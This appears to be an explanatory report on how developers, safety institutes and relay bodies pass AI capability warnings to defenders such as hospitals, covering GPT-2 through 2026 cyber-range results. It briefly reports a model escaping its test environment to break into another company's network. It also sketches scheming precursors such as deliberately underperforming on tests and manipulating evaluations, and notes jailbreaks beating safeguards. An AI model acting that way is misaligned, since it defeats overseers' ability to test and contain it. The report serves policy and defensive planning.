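# How advance warnings about AI capabilities travel from developers to defenders

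## What a capability warning is and when it is early enough

A capability warning is notice that AI systems can do, or soon will do, something that attackers could use. It usually starts with an AI developer, which tests a new model before anyone outside can use it and so may learn weeks or months ahead of everyone else that the model can, for example, break into computer networks. Defenders, who must protect systems or people against a misused capability, mostly work outside AI developers. They run banks, hospitals and water utilities, maintain the free software on which other software depends, make DNA to order, or test samples in public health laboratories. Often a relay body receives the warning and passes it on to them. Relay bodies include safety institutes (government bodies that test AI models), cyber agencies, regulators and sector centres (information sharing and analysis centres,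 or ISACs), through which organisations in one industry exchange security warnings.

A case from 1 December 2026 has all the parts of a capability warning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI connected the models to the network without login details and gave them one objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In a companion post, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency, told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

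That announcement identifies no flaw that a hospital could patch, which is the main difference between a capability warning and the notices that security teams handle every day. A vulnerability report describes one flaw in one product, threat intelligence describes one attacker's tools and habits, and an incident report describes something that has already happened. A capability warning concerns what many attackers may soon be able to do to many systems, so it is harder to act on. There is no update to install and no address to block. The models found a route into Zero Energy that AISI had not planted.

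An incident report can also be a capability warning for everyone who was not a target. In autumn 2025, for example, the AI developer Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that, according to Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), AI conducted almost entirely by itself.

### Four routes from developer to defender

A warning can travel in four ways, and many warnings use more than one.

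- Public statement. The developer publishes what it found, in a blog post or in the technical document that accompanies a new model. Anyone can read it, attackers included.
- Private briefing. The developer tells chosen officials or companies in confidence. It can go into more detail this way, but only the people it invites will hear.
- Early access to the model. The developer lets selected defenders use the model before the public can, or instead of the public (a restricted release). Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, under the name Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an account by Anthropic's own researchers, say that defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. These defenders received a tool along with the warning.
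- Relay through government or a sector centre. The Zero Energy finding took this route, from the institute that ran the test to the agency that advises British organisations.

People who receive a warning in confidence need to know with whom they may share it. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. TLP:RED restricts a message to the individuals who receive it. TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows them to share it with people in their organisation who need to know, and plain TLP:AMBER extends this to the organisation's clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing with the wider professional community but not the public, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. The labels are a convention without legal force, but people who ignore them stop getting messages. A hospital's head of security who hears a TLP:RED warning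 in a meeting may not repeat it to her technicians unless the source agrees, so the hospital can do little with it.

### Did it arrive, and could anyone use it?

To succeed, a capability warning must reach the defender in time, and the defender must believe it and be able to act on it.

Getting a warning to defenders is often not simple. A large bank employs people who read AISI's publications the day they appear, but a small clinic may have one person who looks after both the computers and the telephones.

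Whether a defender can act on a warning depends largely on what comes with it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the steps that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, attached to the Zero Energy result. Haigh advised organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it, know who owns each connected system, and fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. He also advised them to be able to isolate and recover a compromised system while critical services keep running, and to take offline any old system that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. He acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new. Even so, such a list gives a hospital's technicians specific work to do, which a success rate on a simulated network does not.

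Defenders can do more than block the attack itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts society's options into three kinds: measures that avoid a harmful use, measures that defend against it once someone attempts it, and measures that remedy the damage afterwards. Its running example is spear phishing, the use of deceptive emails written for one particular victim. A company can make its staff's contact details harder to collect (avoidance), train staff and limit who may open sensitive files (defence), and plant false documents so that a thief cannot trust the stolen files (remedy). For attacks on critical infrastructure, the paper's remedies include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair. So a hospital that cannot replace its old scanners may still be able to use a warning, by rehearsing a week of working with paper records.

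The evidence behind a capability warning nearly always comes from a test under artificial conditions. Help Net Security lists many such conditions for Zero Energy. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team, human or automated, was responding to the intrusion. One of Windows's protections for stored credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Haigh said that the result did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The missing security team matters a great deal for a bank that monitors its network day and night, but the test was more realistic than these caveats suggest for a hospital that has nobody on watch at weekends.

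### The margin

Whether a warning came in time is a question of subtraction:

margin = day attackers have the capability − day the defender receives the warning − preparation time

Lead time is the difference between the two dates, and preparation time is the time the defender needs to act on the warning. The margin is lead time minus preparation time. If the margin is negative, the warning came too late.

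A hypothetical hospital needs 90 days to prepare for a capability that spreads to attackers 150 days after a developer discovers it. If the warning arrives on day 30, the hospital is ready on day 120. If the warning passes through two relay bodies, which together add 45 days, it arrives on day 75 and the hospital is not ready until day 165, 15 days after the capability has spread to attackers.

| | Direct warning | Through two relay bodies |
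|---|---|---|
| Attackers have the capability | day 150 | day 150 |
| Hospital receives the warning | day 30 | day 75 |
| Lead time | 120 days | 75 days |
| Preparation time | 90 days | 90 days |
| Margin | 30 days | −15 days |

The hospital could have received the warning as late as day 60 and still finished preparing in time. Each day of delay at a relay body reduces the margin by a day, but the relay body can also shorten the preparation. Suppose the cyber agency turns a long technical report into a checklist for hospitals, and this cuts the preparation from 90 days to 40. The warning still arrives on day 75, but the margin is now 35 days, which is more than with the direct warning. On this arithmetic, a relay body helps whenever it saves the defender more days of preparation than it adds in delay.

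A warning with a negative margin can still be useful. On day 150 the hospital has done 75 of its 90 days of work, and if it began with the systems that keep patients alive, the 15 days of exposure may do little harm. The margin also differs between defenders. A software project may be able to repair a flaw in an afternoon, while a bank needs years to replace its cryptography (the subject of another warning in December 2026), so an announcement that is early enough for the project can be far too late for the bank.

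### When do attackers have the capability?

This date is the hardest of the three terms in the formula to know. The best measured guide to it is the open-weight lag, the delay before freely downloadable models match the best closed ones. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes a model's parameters. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored.

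In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best models of any kind in general ability by an average of four months since January. Its measure combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This standard is lenient, because Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. It may be longer still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on non-public tests and closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models.

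A hospital would worry first about cyber skills, where AISI found in July 2026 that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On AISI's 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber.

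Other estimates of the lag are similar. Lyptus Research puts it at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The lag varies by model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, significantly below the most recent frontier models.

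In one case, the developer of a withheld model, Anthropic, judged that the window had closed. In July, AISI had cautioned that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jump of Mythos Preview. At the end of September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models had arrived, and pointed to Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and stands to benefit from the contrast with its own safeguards, but the five-month gap is consistent with the independent estimates.

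AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. More exactly, it is the lead time of a defender who is warned on the day the closed model is released. If the lag is four months, the hospital that needs 90 days to prepare must be warned within a month of the release. If the lag is seven months, the warning can come up to about four months after the release. A briefing before the release adds to the lead time.

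All this assumes that attackers wait for an open-weight model, and some will not. Bernardi and colleagues point out that users can bypass a closed model's safeguards with carefully worded requests (jailbreaking), and that the model itself can be leaked or stolen. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request. The spies in the campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 used Anthropic's own closed model. A break-in may not even require a human attacker. Booz Allen Hamilton recounts that in July 2026 a model escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of another company, Hugging Face. The open-weight lag is therefore a reasonable guide to when ordinary criminals will have a capability, but it overestimates how much time is available to anyone a capable state might want to attack. Those defenders should probably assume that attackers have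 the capability from the day the closed model is released, or earlier.

### Warning too early, or too openly

The earlier a developer gives a warning, the less it knows, and the more of its warnings will be false alarms. The formula omits this, so it implies that an earlier warning is always better. If preparing for an attack costs C, including staff time, and would prevent a loss L, it is worthwhile only when the probability of the attack is greater than C divided by L. A hospital that would spend £300,000 to avert a loss of £6 million should therefore prepare at any probability above 5%. That threshold is low enough to justify acting on many warnings that come to nothing. But after two expensive false alarms, the hospital's board will put a lower probability on the next warning, even if that warning is accurate.

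Openness carries a different risk, because attackers also read public statements. The risk is clearest when the notice contains technical detail. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users in an update. The fixes showed where the vulnerabilities were, and GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

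A criminal group learns much less from a capability warning than from a published fix, but it does learn that something is possible and perhaps which model to try, which saves it some searching. This gives developers a reason to prefer private briefings and strict TLP labels, although fewer defenders then hear the warning. The formula allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. Suppose a public statement reaches the hypothetical hospital on day 30 but also brings the attackers forward by 10 days, to day 140. The margin is then 20 days, compared with −15 for the private warning that came through two relay bodies. The private warning would have been better only if publication had brought the attackers forward by more than 45 days, which is the delay the relay bodies added.

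## 2019 to 2023: the first warnings from developers

AI developers' warnings about capabilities began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to release the full model. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI acknowledged in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. But on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, it produced reasonable text about half the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse or fakes, and automate spam and phishing.

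OpenAI therefore published a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means that someone who finds a flaw in a product tells the manufacturer first and the public after the flaw is fixed. OpenAI told everyone at once because no manufacturer could fix the harms GPT-2 might cause.

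### The staged release of GPT-2

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, the company revised its stance in May and planned to release larger and larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's closing report on the episode, lists the stages of the release. Sizes are in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

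| 2019 | Model released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A better detector, and the final report |

Four research groups could study the larger GPT-2 models before their public release. Cornell University tested whether people believed the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism looked at what extremists could do with the models. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect text from models fine-tuned (trained further) on a special subject, and the University of Oregon studied bias.

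The terms barred a partner from passing the model to anyone else and required it to update OpenAI every four weeks and submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, warned that outside testers under such arrangements may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral third party choose who gets early access.

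The partners' results were mixed. Cornell's survey participants gave the full GPT-2 model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI took the small gain over the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public, as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the model produced propaganda consistent with each ideology.

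OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, below the 99.9% or more that OpenAI had estimated in August a working system would probably need. The shortfall matters most when machines write only a small share of posts. If they wrote 1% of a social network's million daily posts, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts. It would also flag 49,500 posts written by people, about five in every six of those flagged. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990. OpenAI concluded that platforms should combine detectors with human judgment and with metadata, such as how many accounts share one internet address.

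The Middlebury group found that even a weak detector can be useful. The detector it tested missed most of the machine-generated extremist text but almost never flagged human writing. If it flags even one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts, an investigator has good reason to suspect that the network is using a language model.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse by November. Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but nobody who seemed able to do it, and the talk had declined by mid-May. They attributed the talk to press coverage of the February announcement, so the warning probably drew the attention of some would-be attackers. The researchers acknowledged that their method could not reveal much about governments or skilled criminals,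 and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

A lack of reported misuse is therefore hard to interpret. It may mean that the warning was a false alarm, that the delay worked, or that capable attackers hid their activity.

### Critics of the delay

According to VentureBeat, early critics objected that withholding the model hurt scientists who could not afford to build their own. Others called the decision a publicity stunt, and critics made the same charge in 2026 about warnings concerning far more capable models.

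Zellers and colleagues raised a more technical objection. They had built GROVER, a similar model for generating fake news, and found that it could detect fake news from GROVER models with 92% accuracy. They argued that developers should release large generators to help defenders. OpenAI's experiments partly contradicted this, because its best detector was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and it beat detectors of equal size that OpenAI had built from GPT-2.

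Defenders did need examples of the full model's writing, however. Detectors trained on the larger models' text also worked well on the smaller models' text, but not the other way around. OpenAI had published such examples in May, about 250,000 from each model under each of two settings. That dataset was perhaps the most useful part of the warning, because it let anyone start building a detector for the full model six months before its release.

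### Who was supposed to prepare?

OpenAI wanted the public to become more sceptical of text online, researchers to work on countermeasures, and governments to monitor what AI systems could do. In May it also invited organisations that language models might affect to contact it through an online form.

Researchers made the most visible use of the time by building detectors. Gehrmann and colleagues built a tool that highlights suspiciously predictable words, which helped untrained readers improve from 54% to 72% at spotting machine-written text. A team at Facebook's research laboratory also built detectors. OpenAI staff spoke to Congress and to the Global Engagement Center, the US State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation. They also talked with activists and with companies that disinformation campaigns might target.

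Solaiman and colleagues name no email provider, newsroom or social network that changed its defences as a result. Some may not have needed to, because the large platforms already used metadata to catch spam and fake accounts, which works whether a person or a machine writes the message. Ordinary readers were more vulnerable. In the Cornell study, many participants noticed errors in GPT-2's articles but explained them away because the story was plausible.

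The defenders also had less than the full nine months. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student, Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich, decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to show that it was feasible. The lead time was therefore closer to six months than nine against attackers who could only download a model, and shorter still against those who could train one. A leak can also shorten the lead time without notice. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, before releasing the model itself. The model leaked 12 days after the service began.

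Before February 2019, OpenAI did not know whether or how quickly other laboratories would publish similar work, and it later complained that it was unclear whom to contact at a given organisation about unreleased work. It accepted that it would have to alert those affected if it saw real misuse, but Solaiman and colleagues called the right procedure for such notices "an open question". They recommended that AI organisations build communication channels among themselves.

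### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI's public warning about GPT-2 depended on the company deciding that its findings deserved one. When it released the much more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it put such findings in a system card, a document that describes a model's dangers and limits, the tests behind those judgments, and the safeguards in place. Because a system card is a routine document, defenders know where to look, and the developer must write something even when nothing is alarming. However, an important finding may go unnoticed among ordinary ones. OpenAI appended the card to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which was 98 pages long at release (Willison, 2023).

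OpenAI found GPT-4 useful for drafting phishing emails and explaining some software vulnerabilities, but poor at building exploits, the programs that turn a vulnerability into a break-in. A hospital's head of security would have had to work out for herself what to do with these findings. She had a reason to stop teaching staff to recognize fraudulent emails by their clumsy English, but GPT-4 alone was no reason to rush her software updates, because it was poor at building exploits.

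The card also came late. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, and the company had been testing and changing it since then. OpenAI thus had about seven months to learn what GPT-4 could do, while defenders who relied on the card learned it on the day of release. They had no time to prepare for anything that the safeguards failed to stop. For requests that GPT-4 reliably refused, they had until a comparable model without safeguards appeared to prepare, but OpenAI described its safeguards as limited and in some cases brittle.

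A short notice about phishing in, say, December 2022 would have taken OpenAI little effort and given defenders three months' warning. Waiting had some merit, because OpenAI was still changing the model during those months and an early warning might have described abilities that the released version no longer offered.

### The promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Akin Gump, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, 2023). Two of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) concern warnings.

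In the sixth commitment, the companies promised to publish a report much like the system card with every major new model, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities so far as it was responsible to disclose them. The promise covered only public releases of models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4. A company that found a model too dangerous to release, as OpenAI had thought GPT-2 might be, would not have had to publish a report on it.

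In the second commitment, the companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on subjects including "dangerous or emergent capabilities". They would set up or join a forum for this purpose and, as part of that work, engage with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate". Akin Gump's summary says the companies would also share information with civil society and academia, but the text promises only to engage with them. Each company could judge what was appropriate, and the commitment set no deadline and gave hospitals, banks and software maintainers no right to be told anything.

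Within a week, on 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. In their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), they promised to "establish trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders". They did not define "relevant stakeholders", and only developers of frontier models could join. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested the Forum might be the first true AI lobby. A lobby can still pass on warnings, but its members decide which ones, and they have a commercial interest in how dangerous their products appear.

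Three months later, on 25 October, the four companies named Chris Meserole as the Forum's first executive director and announced a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), they were still developing the channel, a "responsible disclosure process", even though some of them had already discovered capabilities relevant to national security. AI laboratories would use it to tell one another about vulnerabilities and potentially dangerous capabilities in their models, and about ways to reduce the danger.

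The Frontier Model Forum met OpenAI's 2019 recommendation for channels among AI organisations. Such a channel helps with a flaw that several developers share, such as a jailbreak that works on all their models, because each developer can fix its own. It does little about a model that writes persuasive phishing emails, because the people who receive them must do much of the preparing. Progress was slow even among developers. The Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement only in 2025, and it is limited to member firms, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

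In late October 2023, no organisation was responsible for passing developers' capability warnings on to defenders. Suppose a developer had discovered that month that its unreleased model could break into hospital networks. The developer could have told a rival or a government official, or published the finding where attackers could also read it. Hospitals had a sector centre that could have relayed the warning to its members within hours, but neither the commitments nor the Forum's founding announcement required anyone to notify the centre.

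## 2023 to 2024: safety institutes and designs for an early-warning system

In November 2023 the British and American governments set up the first official bodies to examine developers' models, each named the AI Safety Institute. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading AI companies agreed to let the British institute (UK AISI) test their models before release. The United States launched its institute (US AISI) the same month inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic* (2024). UK AISI later became the AI Security Institute, and US AISI became CAISI.

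By the spring of 2024, UK AISI had tested one frontier model before its release. In April it tested models that were already public and found that even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards. A hospital could conclude that criminals were already able to get answers that developers meant these models to refuse.

UK AISI also tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with US AISI. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that the institute had only shallow access, because Anthropic described its techniques for getting the model to stop refusing requests as internal. An outside tester with shallow access may miss a dangerous capability that users, with more time and better techniques, eventually find.

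### The duty to report

On 30 October 2023, days before the institutes opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It told the Commerce Department to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" report to the federal government. These are models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) says the developers had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. In practice, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In 2024 few if any existing models were above the general threshold.

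The reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a part of the Commerce Department that mainly administers export controls. In September 2024 the bureau proposed that developers report every quarter, a schedule better suited to regulation than to warning defenders such as hospitals. If a developer discovered a capability the day after filing a report, the government might not hear of it for three months. The hypothetical hospital from earlier, which needs 90 days to prepare, would then be ready on day 180 at best, 30 days after the attackers. That assumes the bureau passed the news on immediately, but it was poorly placed to share reports widely, even with other agencies.

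The duty also had a weak legal basis. It relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that the government had used for limited surveys of the defence industry, and lawyers doubted that the section could support a complex and permanent reporting scheme. The courts never had to decide, because President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

### What the agreements gave access to

On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced that it had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic giving it access to their models. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks and, together with UK AISI, suggest improvements to the models' safety. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic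 Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding.

NIST announced no arrangement for telling defenders what it found. Its feedback would go to the two developers, who could strengthen a model's safeguards but could not repair a hospital's computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. If the institute said nothing about a model, a defender therefore could not tell whether the model was harmless, the institute had not tested it, or the institute had found a problem and told only the developer.

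### The first joint tests

The two institutes first tested a model together in autumn 2024. It was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the access only as lasting a "limited period". Each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with three already available: the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The best result among those three is in brackets.

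| Domain | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Solved 32.5% of 40 challenges (35%) | Solved 36% of "apprentice" level challenges (29%) |
| Biology | Mostly well below human experts on research questions, but sometimes above them when given software tools | Not published |
| Software and AI development | Achieved 57% of the best human improvement to other AI models (48%) | Solved 66% of software tasks (64%) and 47% of general reasoning tasks (35%) |
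| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks worked routinely |

On the American cyber challenges, the new model solved 13 and the best older model solved 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most striking biological result was that the model, with access to bioinformatics software, did better than human experts on multiple-choice questions about DNA and protein sequences. But answering such questions does not show an ability to make a pathogen.

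The testers ran a trial set of tasks, fixed any problems with their prompts and software, and then ran the full tests. In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that users would probably find further ways to improve the model's performance and get past its safeguards. They also noted that their tests cost much less than paying a person to do the same tasks, so a determined attacker could spend more and might get more out of the model. The results were therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum estimate of what the model could do. The institutes cautioned against reading the report as a judgment on whether the model was safe to release.

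Anthropic received the findings before the release. Its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned the joint testing, but the institutes did not publish their results until 19 November, four weeks after the release. The delay did little damage because the model's cyber skills were close to those of models already in use. If the institutes had found a large jump, defenders would have lost those four weeks as well as the time between the test and the release.

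The institutes' next joint test, of OpenAI's o1, followed quickly. It covered the model's abilities in cyber, biology and software development, according to Longterm Wiki. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before it answers, and acknowledged in the system card that such reasoning could increase risks as well as bring benefits (OpenAI, 2024). The company released the model and the card on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also gives 5 December as the release date, so the public again could not see the results before it could use the model.

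### Coordinated disclosure

A five-step design for the missing system to pass warnings from developers to defenders had already appeared in June 2024, under the name "coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities". It drew on interviews with 66 experts and adapted the procedure security researchers use to report software flaws. It aimed to give defenders as much time as possible before attackers knew about a capability or could use it.

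1. A finder discovers the capability. This is usually the developer, but it may be a hired evaluator, an independent researcher, a government tester or a whistleblower.
2. The finder reports to a coordinator, preferably a new office in the US government. A standard form asks which model is involved, what the tests showed, how much computation went into training, and what the developer has done to reduce the danger. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which competitors and spies would want.
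3. The coordinator sorts reports by urgency (triage). The proposed model is a scheme that US officials use for software vulnerabilities. It takes facts such as the likely harm to the public and turns them into an instruction, for example "track", "attend" or "act".
4. Serious reports go to a working group of defenders for that kind of danger. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would lead on cyber, and the health department on biological weapons. The President and the National Security Council would hear of any threat that might kill hundreds of people.
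5. The working group checks the finding and responds. It might use the model to find and repair vulnerabilities, or ask DNA synthesis companies to change how they screen orders. Afterwards it keeps watching for similar capabilities in other models.

Suppose a developer finds halfway through training that its model can break into the archives where hospitals keep scans. The developer reports this on day 3. On day 5 the coordinator marks the report "act" and sends it to the cyber group. CISA finishes repeating the test on day 19. By day 30 the group has used the model to find the flaws in the most common archive programs, told the manufacturers, and sent hospitals a list of things to do. The hypothetical hospital needs 90 days to prepare, so it is ready on day 120, which is 30 days before the attackers are. If the list cuts its preparation to 40 days, it is ready 80 days before them.

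Suppose instead that the developer releases the model on day 30 and an institute publishes the finding four weeks later, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The hospital hears on day 58 and is ready on day 148, with two days to spare. A single slow relay body would use up those two days.

The imagined case runs smoothly partly because the list reached the hospital, but how warnings would get to hospitals is the least developed part of the design. The working groups were supposed to include companies and civil society, but the tentative membership lists contain only federal bodies. The cyber group has offices from the energy department and the Treasury but none from the health department. Somebody at CISA would have to think to bring in the officials responsible for hospitals, and those officials would then have to find a way to reach thousands of hospitals. The hospitals' own sector centre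 could reach them, but the design gives it no defined role.

A 2024 US Senate plan had raised the idea of a sector centre for AI risks in general. The coordinated disclosure proposal favoured a government office, because capability reports can affect national security and a general centre might receive too many reports to handle the urgent ones quickly. These are good reasons for a government office to receive the reports, but weaker reasons to leave sector centres out of the last step, since a centre can pass on precautions without seeing the original report.

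### Should developers be forced to report?

The proposal favoured a law requiring developers to report. Without one, a developer has reasons to keep quiet: a leak could reveal its trade secrets or damage its reputation, and a model that works out classified nuclear information might expose it to prosecution. A law could also set deadlines, as US law does by requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

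The main argument for a voluntary scheme is that it could start at once. The coordinator would sign an agreement with each developer, promising to keep reports confidential and use them only for agreed purposes. In return, the developer would promise complete and accurate reports. A body outside government could run the scheme, and could probably hire staff faster than a government agency. Under a mandatory system, if the law defines dangerous capabilities vaguely, developers will protect themselves by reporting everything, and the coordinator may miss an important report.

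In the imagined case, a voluntary scheme works as well as a mandatory one because the developer takes part. But a developer with an embarrassing finding or a release date to protect has the most reason to stay out, and its finding may be the one hospitals most need to hear about. A law seems better for the few companies that build the strongest models, provided it says clearly what they must report.

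### The zoning taxonomy

Coordinated disclosure begins when someone finds a dangerous capability. Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted developers to give notice before that point. They found that under existing arrangements information arrived too late, often only on the day of release. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o nearly three months after the model. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than usual, but had not said when.

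Pistillo and Stix's solution relies on precursors, which are simpler skills a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. They compare this to a burglar, who must hold tools before he can pick locks, and pick locks before he can empty a vault. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers chart the chains of events that could end in an accident.

To set the zones, developers would first agree on a red line, a level of risk unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They would then work backwards through the skills that lead to it and place each skill in a zone according to how close it is to the line. Pistillo and Stix illustrate this with scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the early zones, a model can reason about itself and about others' ability to affect it. Further along, it can reason that it is more likely to achieve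 its goals if nobody discovers them. Closer still, it can deliberately do badly on tests to hide its capabilities. In the last zone, it can manipulate its evaluations without anyone noticing.

A scale for break-ins would matter more to a hospital. Its zones might be, in order, explaining a known vulnerability, writing an exploit for it, combining several exploits to move through a network, and taking over a well-defended network without human help. GPT-4 would have been in the first zone in 2023, and the models that took over Zero Energy in 2026 would be in the last one or close to it.

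Developers would report each precursor to a safety institute as soon as their own tests revealed it. The zone would determine how strictly the institute guards the report. Ordinary confidentiality might be enough for an early precursor, while the institute might mark a report about a later one as controlled information. It could classify a report about a skill close to the red line, restricting it to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Institutes would also alert their counterparts in other countries if those counterparts could protect the information equally well.

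The main difficulty is that a precursor skill is necessary for the dangerous one but does not guarantee it or show when it will arrive. A model may stay in one zone for two years, or its successor may jump three zones in a single training run. Developers would also have to agree on the chain of skills in advance, and a model might reach the same result by a route they had not included. A hospital could still use the zones to plan its budget, but not to decide which month to cancel staff leave.

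### Money, liability, secrets and false alarms

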